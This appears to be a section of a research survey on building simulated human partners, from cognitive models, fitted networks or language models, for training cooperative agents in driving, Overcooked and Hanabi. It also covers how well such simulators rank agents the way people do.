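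A speaker that shortens its messages saves itself effort, but its listener might have to think harder about each one. Vaduguru and colleagues timed their listeners to check whether this happened. On an image's last appearance, people responded faster to the speaker that had learned to be brief than to the speakers with longer messages. They responded slowly to human speakers who kept changing their wording.

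## Choosing between a cognitive model and a model fitted to data

Every cognitive model leaves something out, such as a person's irritation with a pushy partner. A designer who has recordings of people can instead fit a flexible model, such as a neural network, without deciding in advance what matters. The fitted model can capture what the cognitive model leaves out, but only in situations close to its data. A cognitive model needs little data because only a few parameters are unknown, and it extends to new situations if its assumptions hold there.

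Suppose people respond correctly 95% of the time in ten kinds of situation and 65% of the time in ten others. A simple theory that assumes the same chance of a correct response in all 20 has one number to estimate, while a fitted model has 20. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each when the observations are spread evenly over the situations.

| Observations in total | Error of the theory | Error of the fitted model |
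|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The fitted model becomes more accurate at about 120 observations, but it still has no prediction for a 21st situation.

A less accurate predictor can be the better training partner. In the rely-or-hedge game, the agent should rely on people in all 20 situations, because they are correct either 95% or 65% of the time, and both rates are above the 60% threshold. The theory's estimate of about 80% is wrong in every situation, but it is also above the threshold, so the agent still makes the right choice. With five observations per situation, the fitted model puts the chance below 60% in about a quarter of the harder situations, and the agent hedges there when it should rely. But if people were correct only 45% of the time in the harder situations, the theory would wrongly make the agent rely on them there, however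 much data the designer collected.

### A merging task with simulated drivers

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car in the middle of three lanes approaches two trucks that block the middle and right lanes. Another driver is a little way behind. The robot does best by moving into the left lane ahead of the driver, who will slow down to make room.

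The researchers compared three ways of learning to do this.

- The theory-of-mind robot assumes that the driver picks the plan with the highest reward, given the robot's own plan. The reward is a weighted sum of five considerations, such as keeping away from other cars and making progress. The robot learns the weights from recorded driving.
- The black-box robot fits a neural network that predicts the driver's plan from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan. It makes no assumption about what the driver wants.
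- The model-free robot doesn't predict the driver at all and learns what to do from its reward.

The first two use the same planner, which looks only a few steps ahead. Let u be the robot's plan, v(u) the predicted response of the driver, and R the robot's reward. The planner improves u by following

dR/du = ∂R/∂u + (∂R/∂v)(dv/du).

The last factor, dv/du, is the robot's influence on the driver. Both models began with recordings of the driver alone on the road. The theory predicts that the driver will slow down when the robot moves closer, because the risk of a collision rises. A robot using the theory could therefore merge ahead of the driver before it had any data on how the driver responds to it. The network's data included no reactions to the robot, so its dv/du was close to zero, and a robot using the network let the driver pass and merged behind.

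More data improved the theory-of-mind robot but not the black-box one. Recordings of a robot driving steadily near the driver contained only mild reactions, and the black-box robot's network did not extrapolate from them to the stronger reaction a merge would cause. Letting the black-box robot collect its own data didn't help either. Because it never tried to merge ahead, its data contained no examples of a driver making room, which left it with no reason to try. The overcautious agent in the rely-or-hedge game gets stuck in the same way.

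The black-box robot improved only when the researchers gave it recordings of a robot that already drove optimally with this driver. It then scored about the same as the theory-of-mind robot using roughly ten times as much data, although on average it still let the driver pass first. The model-free robot used several orders of magnitude more data and never came close to that score.

In this first experiment, the driver was a program that followed the theory exactly, so the conditions were ideal for the theory. Swamy and colleagues add that it was also lucky in its first recordings. If those had led it to give no weight to collisions, it could have got stuck in the same way as the network.

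### Why the wrong theory still did well

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways without changing the theory's assumptions. One driver couldn't see cars in its blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one swerved away as soon as the robot turned slightly towards its lane. Others had weaker controls, differed in where they found a nearby car uncomfortable, or panicked and stopped when a car came close behind. The aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot.

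The theory-of-mind robot did better at first with all of them. The black-box robot, again given ideal data where possible, caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. The theory's predictions were often wrong, but its errors offset the planner's short horizon.

Suppose a robot that merges ahead of an aggressive driver loses 2 points within the few steps its planner considers, because the cars get close, and gains 5 points later. With an accurate prediction, the planner counts only the loss, so the robot waits. The theory wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down, so the planner calculates an immediate gain, and the robot merges and ends up 3 points ahead. If the later gain were 1 point instead of 5, the same wrong prediction would leave the robot 1 point worse off. With the accurate prediction, a planner that looked far enough ahead would make the right choice in both cases.

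Some of the changed drivers were also slower than the original, which made merging easier. This again helped the theory-of-mind robot when the researchers tested models trained with the original driver on the changed ones. The theory's predictions still led the robot to merge, while the network's predictions became poor in situations unlike its training data.

Swamy and colleagues warn that in another task the theory's errors could combine badly with a short horizon. They expect a black-box model to outperform the theory eventually if it has enough data of the right kind. They designed the task so that influence would matter. In an earlier version, where the robot came up behind a driver to make them move over, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. All the drivers were programs, so the study can't show how far real drivers depart from the theory or how they would feel about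 a robot that cuts in.

### Starting a fitted model from a good guess

A designer can combine the two approaches. A neural network normally starts from random settings, which amounts to guessing at first that people act at random. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) start from optimal play instead, since people usually play closer to optimally than at random.

1. Train an agent by self-play in many different Overcooked kitchens.
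2. Copy its network as the starting point for a clone.
3. Train the copy on recorded human play. In one version, only the last layer changes.
4. Train the final agent with the resulting partner.

The recordings covered one game in each of 40 kitchens. An ordinary clone trained on them never delivered a soup when it played with a copy of itself in five new kitchens. The clones that started from optimal play delivered soups, and their scores were much closer to those of the simulated human that produced the recordings.

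Their predictions of single actions were no better than the ordinary clone's. The average error was 1.60 for the ordinary clone, 1.70 for the one that started from optimal play, and 1.61 when only the last layer changed. A uniform guess over the six actions would score 1.79. The ordinary clone kept its error low by predicting too often that the player would wait, which was the most common action. A designer who compared only these errors would have chosen the ordinary clone, even though it can't cook.

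Agents trained with the better partners also scored highest in almost all of the five kitchens, sometimes by small margins, while an agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent. But the test partner was again a simulated human. It planned sensibly but waited half the time, so a model that starts from optimal play suits it well. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two other simulated humans that made different mistakes. In a game with several conventions, the clone could also inherit a self-play convention that people don't use.

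A cognitive model can also supply the starting point for a model fitted to data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) used a psychological model of how people choose between gambles to predict choices for about 100,000 invented problems. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions, then adjusted it slowly using people's real choices.

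With 1% of a dataset of 13,006 problems, the network's mean squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.039 for a network that started from random settings. With all the training data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. The theory therefore helped a lot when data were scarce but made almost no difference once all the data were used, as in the example with 20 situations. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) uses a simpler starting point, training a model on the calculations that a rational choice requires. Both studies measured prediction, and neither trained an agent to work with people.

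### Generating a range of partners

A single clone averages over people who play differently. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* describes a network that learns a space of partners from recorded games, where the players can be people or programs. One part of the network, the encoder, condenses a player's game into 16 numbers, z. Another part, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximizes

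Σ log p(aₜ | z, earlier play) − w × KL(q(z | game), N(0, I)).

The sum rewards accurate predictions of each action aₜ. The second term, with weight w, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard normal distribution N(0, I). Keeping the two distributions close means a z drawn at random usually gives a sensible partner. As with the Boltzmann policy distribution, the designer draws z once per episode.

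When only a few dozen human games are available, the network can learn mostly from simulated players and then adapt to human play. The researchers encoded the human games, averaged their values of the latent variable z, and generated new partners from values near that average. They also adjusted the decoder to fit the human data.

The test paired the agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version of it with tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The simulated players came from three methods: fictitious co-play, a maximum-entropy method that pushes partners to vary their actions, and CoMeDi, which favours partners that cooperate badly with each other. "Direct" means that the agent trained with the simulated players themselves or, for recorded people, with a single clone.

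| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Harder kitchen, direct | Harder kitchen, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy, shifted towards people | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

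Training with generated partners produced better agents in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant. The exception was the harder kitchen when the only data came from recorded people, which was too little to learn a space of partners.

The value of human data depended on the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with a clone did worse than two of the three agents trained directly with simulated populations. In the harder kitchen, it did better than all three, and the best agent's lead over it (93.1 against 85.3) was not significant (p = 0.43). A plain clone therefore remained competitive in the kitchen where strategies were most varied. The scores also don't isolate how much the shift towards people added, because training with the same simulated players without the shift already gave a score of 88.3.

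The 16 numbers have no fixed psychological meaning, unlike a reaction time or a planning depth. So a designer can't set them from published research or use them to specify, for example, a partner who reacts 100 milliseconds later.

### Keeping search close to human play

Clones often play worse than the people they imitate. The house-building study corrected this by combining a clone with planning. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used a similar mixture in Hanabi, where the probability of action a is

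P(a) ∝ clone(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Q(a) is the expected score after action a, as estimated by a search, and a larger λ keeps the partner closer to the clone. Suppose the clone chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, but the search estimates a score 2 points higher for B. The partner then chooses B 12% of the time with λ = 10, 45% with λ = 1 and 86% with λ = 0.5. Varying λ therefore produces partners of different skill who all play in a recognisably human way.

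The researchers began with a clone trained on about 240,000 human games, used this mixture to generate 250,000 stronger games, and trained a partner on those. They then trained an agent with that partner, penalizing moves that people rarely make, and added search during play. A simpler agent trained with the plain clone.

In a first test, 56 people of mixed ability each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. The average scores were 17.18 for the new agent, 16.73 for the simpler one and 14.54 for the human experts, and the difference between the two agents was not significant. In a second test, expert players averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with the new agent and 21.21 over 111 games with the simpler one (p = 0.097). This is weak evidence that training with the better partner helped, especially since the new agent also differed in how it trained and chose its moves.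 The simpler agent's results are evidence that a plain clone can be a good training partner when it has learned from a very large number of games.

### Centaur and the dispute over what it captures

Most designers will never have 240,000 recorded games of their own task, but they could instead use a model fitted to human behaviour in many other tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

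Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of 64% to the choices of participants who were not in its training data, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models. It also predicted people's choices better than a cognitive model when the researchers changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a choice between two.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur with the task instructions removed or replaced with an order always to answer "J". On the four tasks they tested, it still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did, although less well than with the real instructions. When they left only the list of earlier choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the answers. This matters for a simulated partner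 because a designer would have to use instructions to explain a new game to the model.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the objection on 27 experiments with eight smaller models of the same type. When they removed the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When they also removed what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models did worse than guessing. So these models do use the content of a task, even if they make little use of the instructions.

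The same study found a limit that matters more for coordination. Models with about one billion parameters or fewer could match the original within the experiments used for training, but larger models did clearly better in 18 new experiments. Only three of the 14 trained models outperformed the best ordinary language model there. A small model would take much less compute to run for the millions of steps that an agent needs, but it would probably predict poorly in a new coordination game.

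Good predictions also don't guarantee realistic behaviour when a model acts by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice. If someone switches every ten rounds, the model is right about 90% of the time because it can copy the person's latest choice. As a partner, it would never switch. The paper also reports that the behaviour Centaur generated differed systematically from people's across three tasks.

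Binz and colleagues had found a closer match between Centaur and people. In one simulation, Centaur scored 54.1 and people scored 52.8, and both explored in similar ways. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's behaviour as often hard to distinguish from people's, but recommends continual checks against new human data. Such checks seem necessary, since a news article in Science (2025) reported that Centaur could recall an unrealistic number of digits and react faster than any person.

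*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. This matters less for training an agent than unrealistic behaviour would, because the agent responds only to what its partner does. None of these results comes from an agent that trained with Centaur, so they do not show how useful it is as a partner.

### What recent studies add about training

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give partial evidence that a better-fitting partner also trains a better agent. The clearest evidence is from Suh and colleagues, whose participants preferred the trained assistant to the original only when the simulated user in its training had learned from real messages. In the house-building study, people worked with an assistant trained with only one of the eight simulated partners, and Simmons and colleagues have not yet reported results from their test with people.

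None of these studies had people work with agents that differed only in whether their training partner came from a theory or from data. The Boltzmann policy distribution came close in 2022, but its test partner was a clone, which may have favoured the agents trained with one.

### A procedure for choosing

A designer can work through the choice in this order.

1. List the decisions that depend on the partner. If the agent should do the same thing with every plausible partner, the simplest partner will do.
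2. Count the recordings of the situations behind those decisions, since a large total may contain few of them. With almost none, use a cognitive model. With a few dozen games, start a network from optimal play or a cognitive model and then fit it, or generate partners from simulated players and shift them towards people. With hundreds of thousands of games, use a clone, with search to add skill.
3. Train a first agent and look at the situations it creates. Where these differ from the recordings, rely on a theory or record people in them.
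4. Keep the situation the same, change the agent's plan, and check whether the partner's response changes as a person's would. If it doesn't, more recordings of the same kind won't help. The designer has to build in the reaction, or have the agent try the missing action with people where this is safe.
5. Train one agent with the theory and another with the fitted model, and test each with the other's partner. If an agent does badly, find the decision responsible and collect human data on it.
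6. If no data are available, compare the costs of the two possible mistakes.

Suppose a theory predicts that people will respond correctly 80% of the time and a fitted model predicts 50%. In the rely-or-hedge game, relying loses 1 point if the fitted model is right, and hedging loses 2 if the theory is right. The agent should rely on people if the theory has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If relying lost 20 points instead of 1 when the fitted model is right, that chance would have to exceed 91%.

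For the merging car, the lack of recordings and the importance of the driver's reaction both favour a cognitive model. But a driver who refuses to make room could cause a collision, so the designer should also include aggressive drivers in training and have the robot give up the merge when the driver doesn't slow down.

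## Checking whether simulated partners rank agents as people do

A designer can compare trained agents much more cheaply with simulated test partners than with people. The comparison is useful if rank agreement is high, meaning that simulated partners and people put the agents in the same order. Published studies often confirm which agent is best but give much less evidence about the order of the rest.

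### Scores, differences, order and reasons

Suppose four agents have played with people and with three simulated partners, and earned these average scores.

| Agent | People | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 60 | 59 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| C | 48 | 78 | 39 | 50 |
| D | 20 | 50 | 38 | 21 |

Partner 1 scores every agent 30 points too high but gets the differences between agents right. Partner 2 ranks the agents correctly but understates how bad agent D is. Partner 3's scores are within 2 points of people's for every agent, but it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

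Which error matters depends on the decision. A designer who only wants to find the best agent could use any of the three partners. Deciding whether A is worth a higher price than B requires an accurate difference between their scores, and deciding whether A is good enough to release requires an accurate score for A.

A designer who wants to improve agent D also needs to know why it fails. If D blocks people in a corridor but does badly in simulation because it cooks slowly, making it cook faster will raise its simulated score but help people little. A simulation can rank agents correctly even when it misrepresents why they fail with people. In *Watch-And-Help*, the simulated partner and real people ranked three helpers the same way, but the simulated partner kept competing with a misguided helper, while people worked around it.

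Kang and colleagues looked for reasons by counting collisions between the agent and the person per soup delivered. Their own agent had the fewest collisions and the highest ratings for smooth collaboration. They took these measurements only in games with people, so the study can't show whether the human proxies would have revealed the same problems.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau is a common measure of rank agreement. Take every pair of agents, and let C be the number of pairs that people and the simulated partner put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. With n agents and no ties,

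τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Four agents form six pairs, and Partner 3 reverses one of them, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

A handful of agents is too few to validate a simulator, because a simulator can match people's ranking of so few by chance. Four agents can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would match people perfectly one time in 24 and reach a rank correlation of at least 0.67 one time in six. If a researcher tried six such simulators independently, the chance that at least one would match people perfectly is 23%.

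A random ranking of eight agents reaches a τ of 0.57 or more only about 3% of the time, so a simulator with a τ of 0.57 is probably better than chance. But it still orders six of the 28 pairs of agents differently from people, so it may be too inaccurate for choosing between similar agents.

Including a very weak agent also raises τ, because almost any simulator will rank it last. With four agents, that makes three of the six pairs correct, but none of those three compares two agents that a designer would seriously consider.

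### Studies that tested the same agents both ways

In the November 2026 Overcooked study, Zhang and colleagues assigned each of their 73 participants to the Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit kitchen to play one game with each of six agents. The researchers' own agent, trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, scored highest with people in both kitchens. It also had the highest average score with cloned human proxies across five kitchens. A random ranking of the six agents would put the same agent first one time in six. The paper gives the other agents' scores only as charts.

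The researchers in that study fitted each test clone to only three to five recorded games. People found the winning agent more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives simulated results for the adaptive agent in the 119-person study mentioned earlier. It compares that agent with one trained on generated partners and with a plain best response to a population. The test partners had hidden preferences, such as for washing plates. The table shows average scores in the three kitchens that people also used.

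| Kitchen | Adaptive agent | Trained on generated partners | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

When paired with people, the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than both rivals across the three kitchens combined. The study doesn't report the human scores separately for Forced Coordination, where the simulation predicted a different winner. People also played with a slower agent, because the researchers limited how often it could act to match human players. Judging from the reported test statistics, about 86 people seem to have remained after the researchers removed inactive players.

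*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) provides enough numbers to check a whole ranking of agents. Its agent, also called CooT, adapts to a partner using records of their last five games together. The paper compares CooT with an agent trained with hidden-utility partners, an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population, and an imitator of agents that had learned to work with particular partners. In Coordination Ring, 36 people each played eight rounds with every agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested the agents with three sets of simulated partners.

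| Agent | Main simulated set | Second set | Third set | People | People's rating of collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 53.0 | 3.4 |
| Imitator | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 51.0 | 2.0 |
| Hidden utility | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 |

Comparing each simulated set with people's scores gives a τ of −0.33 for the main set, 0 for the second and 0.67 for the third. The top-ranked agent and the agreement with people both changed across the sets, although the paper describes relative performance as stable.

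Several of these agents score too close together to rank reliably. In the main set, the top three are within 3 points, and the hidden-utility agent's score has a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs. With people, the maximum-entropy agent and the imitator are 2 points apart. Depending on how these closely scored agents are ordered, τ for the main set could be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.67.

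The rankings from simulated partners and from people differ most clearly for the hidden-utility agent. It scored slightly less with people than with the main set of simulated partners, while the other three agents scored 13 to 25 points more. It also received the most negative comments, from 21 of the 36 participants. Unlike the simulated partners, which followed fixed policies, people could change their approach from round to round, and this may have helped some agents more than others.

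Kang and colleagues tested their agent with 40 people in one-minute games. It scored highest in all five kitchens, with both people and human proxies. Earlier methods did well only in some kitchens, though the paper again shows their scores only in charts.

An older paper, *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives complete rankings of five methods with three kinds of simulated partner. One kind, behaviour-preferring partners, has hidden preferences like those in hidden-utility self-play. The researchers generate many of these partners and keep a set that require different responses from the agent. The table shows the ranks in Counter Circuit. COLE trains an agent with an evolving population.

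| Method | People | Behaviour-preferring partners | Human proxies | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum entropy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The paper reports rank agreement as Spearman's correlation. Converted to Kendall's tau (τ), the agreement with people is 1 for the behaviour-preferring partners, 0.4 for the human proxies and 0 for the self-play partners. Every kind of partner ranked the self-play agent last. Without that agent, τ stays at 1 for the behaviour-preferring partners but drops to 0 for the human proxies and −0.67 for the self-play partners.

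The proxies did better in Coordination Ring, where their τ was 0.8, the same as the behaviour-preferring partners' and higher than the self-play partners' 0.6. A simulator that ranks agents well in one kitchen may therefore do poorly in another.

The next table summarises these comparisons and adds the two studies of household helpers described earlier.

| Study | Simulated test partners | Did people give the same order? |
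|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, six agents | Human proxies | Same winner |
| Li and colleagues, three agents | Partners with hidden preferences | Same winner in two of three kitchens, when compared with people's combined scores |
| Wang, Chuang and colleagues, four agents | Partners with hidden preferences | No, with τ from −0.33 to 0.67 |
| Kang and colleagues | Human proxies | Same winner in all five kitchens |
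| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, five agents | Behaviour-preferring partners | Almost, with τ of 0.8 and 1 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the same agents | Human proxies | Partly, with τ of 0.8 and 0.4 |
| *Watch-And-Help*, three helpers | Planner | Yes |
| *NOPA*, three helpers | Planner | Yes |

In every study that confirms only the winner, the winner is the researchers' own new method. Researchers may be less likely to publish a method that wins in simulation but loses with people, so these studies probably overstate how often winners in simulation also win with people. The complete rankings are more informative, and they show less agreement between simulation and people.

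### When scores and preferences differ

An agent can score well with people who dislike working with it. In the CooT study, the imitator scored 10 points more than the hidden-utility agent, but people rated it lower for collaboration and adaptability. The τ between people's scores and their ratings of collaboration was 0.67. The link between scores and ratings was much weaker among Siu and colleagues' Hanabi players.

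How good a simulator looks also depends on the human measure used. In the CooT study, using people's ratings of collaboration as the standard raises τ for the three simulated sets from −0.33, 0 and 0.67 to 0, 0.33 and 1. The simulated partners produced only scores, so the tests were not designed to predict ratings. With four agents, this improvement could easily be luck.

Li and colleagues found a smaller difference between scores and ratings. Their adaptive agent scored significantly higher than both other agents, but its advantage in ratings of fluency and trust was significant only over the plain best response.

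### When the same kind of model trains and judges the agent

A test is circular if the test partner shares the training partner's errors. In the rely-or-hedge game, an agent trained with a partner that is more reliable than real people learns to rely on people when it should hedge. A test partner built from the same faulty theory is also too reliable, so the test ranks this agent above one that hedges. Running more simulated games makes the designer more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

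Fitting the test partner to different recordings, as Carroll and colleagues did, helps if the error comes from chance features of the training data, but not if the recordings or the model's assumptions are wrong in the same way both times. For example, a second clone fitted to other skilled players will still misrepresent beginners.

Li and colleagues' results show that an agent can score much higher when its test partners resemble its training partners. They trained a plain best response with each of three populations and tested each version with new partners that had hidden preferences. In their Ring kitchen, it scored 289 after training with fictitious co-play partners, 336 after training with a maximum-entropy population, and 640 after training with partners that also had hidden preferences. The agent trained on generated partners scored between 369 and 395 whichever population supplied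 the data, so it ranked above the plain best response for the first two populations and below it for the third.

This gain may be real, because training with partners who have hidden preferences may prepare agents better for working with people. The simulated test can't distinguish between the two explanations. In the other three kitchens, the choice of population affected the plain best response's score less.

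Language drift is an extreme form of circularity. When Lazaridou and colleagues tested six speakers with their own model listeners, the resulting ranking correlated negatively with people's success rates (τ = −0.33).

### The Hanabi proxies

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge is the most careful attempt so far to provide shared human proxies for testing agents. Dizdarević and colleagues built two proxies for two-player Hanabi and two for the three-player version.

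1. They fitted a network with memory to recorded games and kept the version that scored highest in self-play.
2. They improved it through further self-play, minimising (1 − λ) × L + λ × KL(clone, proxy). L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and the second term penalises the proxy for choosing actions with different probabilities from the clone's.
3. They set λ between 0.1 and 0.3. When they tried λ = 0 for comparison, the agent soon lost the human conventions and worked poorly with the proxies.

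The second step mainly corrected the clones' tendency to lose games. In two-player self-play, the clones scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%. With three players, the rates fell from 76% and 66% to 0.3% and 0.2%.

The researchers then checked whether the proxies still played like people. In two-player games, the proxies predicted 63% of recorded human moves and the clones about 67%. In three-player games, the figures were 44% and 51%. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played. The proxies and clones could play together, although their average scores were much lower when two clones joined one proxy.

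None of these checks involved a live player. The clones are a weak independent test because each proxy started as a copy of a clone and was penalized for departing from it. The recorded games show how members of one community play with each other, but an agent from outside will often break their conventions. The proxies use the history of the game and can respond to unexpected moves, but nobody has tested whether they respond as people would. Dizdarević and colleagues call direct play with people the ultimate validation and leave it to future work.

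The recordings may also understate how often people fail. The lowest score is 1 in the two-player data and 2 in the three-player data, so the recordings include no game that a team lost through a third mistake. A proxy fitted to these games therefore has little information about how people play when a game is going badly.

Each entrant gets a single run of 1,000 games. Scores range from 0 to 25, so their standard deviation is at most 12.5 and the standard error of a 1,000-game average is at most 0.4. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why the best two-player entry, an off-belief learning agent, averaged 21.04 points and the next, an agent trained with a clone, averaged 19.41.

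But these 1,000 games involve only two proxies, both fitted to the same recordings. They accurately measure how well an agent plays with those two partners, though they give much less information about how it would play with 1,000 different people.

Entrants can train on only a small public sample of the recordings. To show what more data could achieve, the organisers trained another agent with a clone built from the entire dataset. It scored 22.59, more than any entry and almost as much as the proxies' own 22.76. The organisers list this as a reference score, not a competing entry, because the agent had in effect trained with a partner very similar to the proxies used to evaluate it.

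The challenge also scores entrants on how well they predict human moves, but this is a poor substitute for measuring how well they play. Among the seven trained two-player agents, a clone fitted to the small public sample predicted moves best but averaged only 2.12 points. Across all seven, the rank correlation (τ) between prediction and playing performance is −0.14.

Some evidence suggests that the proxies rank two methods correctly. Off-belief learning ranks above other-play with the proxies, as it did with Cui and colleagues' earlier clone and among the people who rated agents for Siu and colleagues. The scores were less consistent. Other-play agents scored about five points more with these proxies than with the earlier clone, although the agents came from different training runs.

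### A test procedure

A designer can test a simulated partner's rankings as follows.

1. Before any testing, fix the agents, the measures, and the rules for excluding games.
2. Train each method several times, and sample from all the runs.
3. Choose test partners that differ from the training partners in their data and their assumptions, and report results for each kind separately.
4. Let each person play with several agents in random order, without identifying the agents.
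5. Use the same agents, at the same speed, with people and with simulated partners.
6. Record how people rate each agent, when they collide with it or wait for it, and whether they would play with it again.
7. Compare the rankings, and report how uncertain each one is.

Fixing the measure in advance matters because reasonable measures can rank the same agents differently. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, fictitious co-play has a slightly higher average than other-play (14.01 against 13.91) but a lower median (16 against 19). A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could rank either method first.

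The partners' abilities can also affect how agents rank. Suppose the best possible score is 40 with a weak partner and 140 with a strong one. Agent A scores 40 with the weak partner and 100 with the strong one, while agent B scores 10 and 140. B has the higher average, 75 to 70. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead divide each score by the score of a best response to that partner. A has the higher average on this measure, called best-response proximity, by 0.86 to 0.63. The best possible score with people is unknown, so a designer who uses this measure in simulation needs a different one for the human test.

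Training each method several times keeps one lucky run from determining the ranking. In the main simulated set of the CooT study, the hidden-utility method averaged 2.8 points more than CooT. If scores vary between runs roughly as the reported standard deviations suggest, CooT would still come out ahead about 40% of the time when comparing one run from each method. Kang and colleagues drew their agents for the human study from five runs per method, and Zhang and colleagues used eight.

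Having each person play with several agents removes much of the variation due to skill from the comparison. Suppose differences in skill make people's scores vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, each person's skill affects their score equally with either agent, and chance adds a standard deviation of 20 points in each game. If 40 people play one game with each of two agents, the standard error of the difference between the agents' average scores is 4.5 points. If 80 people play one game each, half with each agent, it is 10 points, although the number of games is the same. People also improve with practice, so the order of the agents needs to be random to avoid favoring those played later.

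Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in the ranking by drawing participants and training runs at random with replacement, recalculating both rankings and τ, and repeating thousands of times. For each pair of agents, they should report how often one comes out ahead. A pair that changes order in 40% of the repetitions is close to a tie, and a simulator shouldn't lose much credit for getting it wrong.

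It also helps to split the participants into random halves and calculate τ between the halves' rankings. If that τ is only 0.5, a simulator with a τ of 0.5 may be about as good as the data can show. The planned landing-game study includes many of these precautions.

### Language models as simulated users

The simulated partner for a conversational agent is often a language model that plays the user. An October 2026 replication of a study of people's reliance on AI tested whether such models could serve as proxies for participants. The best proxy misestimated the difference in reliance between domains by 8.3 percentage points. An error of that size can reverse any smaller real difference.

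Seshadri and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users gave inaccurate estimates of how often agents succeeded at their tasks. Such errors don't necessarily change the ranking. If two agents succeed with 60% and 55% of people, and the simulated user lowers both figures by 10 points, the first agent still ranks higher. But if the first agent asks more questions, and the simulated user answers them less clearly than people would, its figure might fall by 10 points while the other's stays the same, which would reverse the ranking. A designer therefore has to check whether the error differs between agents as well as its average size.

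In two studies described earlier, simulated partners ranked agents differently from people. One of Suh and colleagues' simulated users ranked a trained assistant above the original, but people didn't prefer the trained one. Wright and Suhr's machine listener ranked three trained speakers above the untrained one, but all three did worse with people.

The same checks apply to cognitive models, which can also predict average behaviour well and still rank agents incorrectly. But the size of the errors measured with language models can't be assumed to hold for cognitive models, because the causes differ. A language model may predict people's behaviour incorrectly because of what it learned from text or how the designer worded its instructions, neither of which affects a model of reaction times. A cognitive model may, for example, leave out a habit that people have or assume the wrong depth of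 reasoning.

When a model's parameters have a psychological meaning, the designer can repeat the ranking across the whole plausible range of a parameter, which is harder to do with a language model. In the rely-or-hedge game, if the plausible range for the chance of a correct response, based on studies of people, is 65% to 95%, the agent that relies on its partner ranks first throughout. If the range is 50% to 80%, the order reverses at 60%, and the designer needs more human data to choose between the agents.

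A ranking that holds across the range can still be wrong if the model leaves something out. In the ten-round convention game, an agent that always plays B beats one that always plays A with any partner that learns at least as quickly as the fast learner. That order can reverse when people are able to quit, but varying the learning rate within that range would not show this because the model leaves out quitting.
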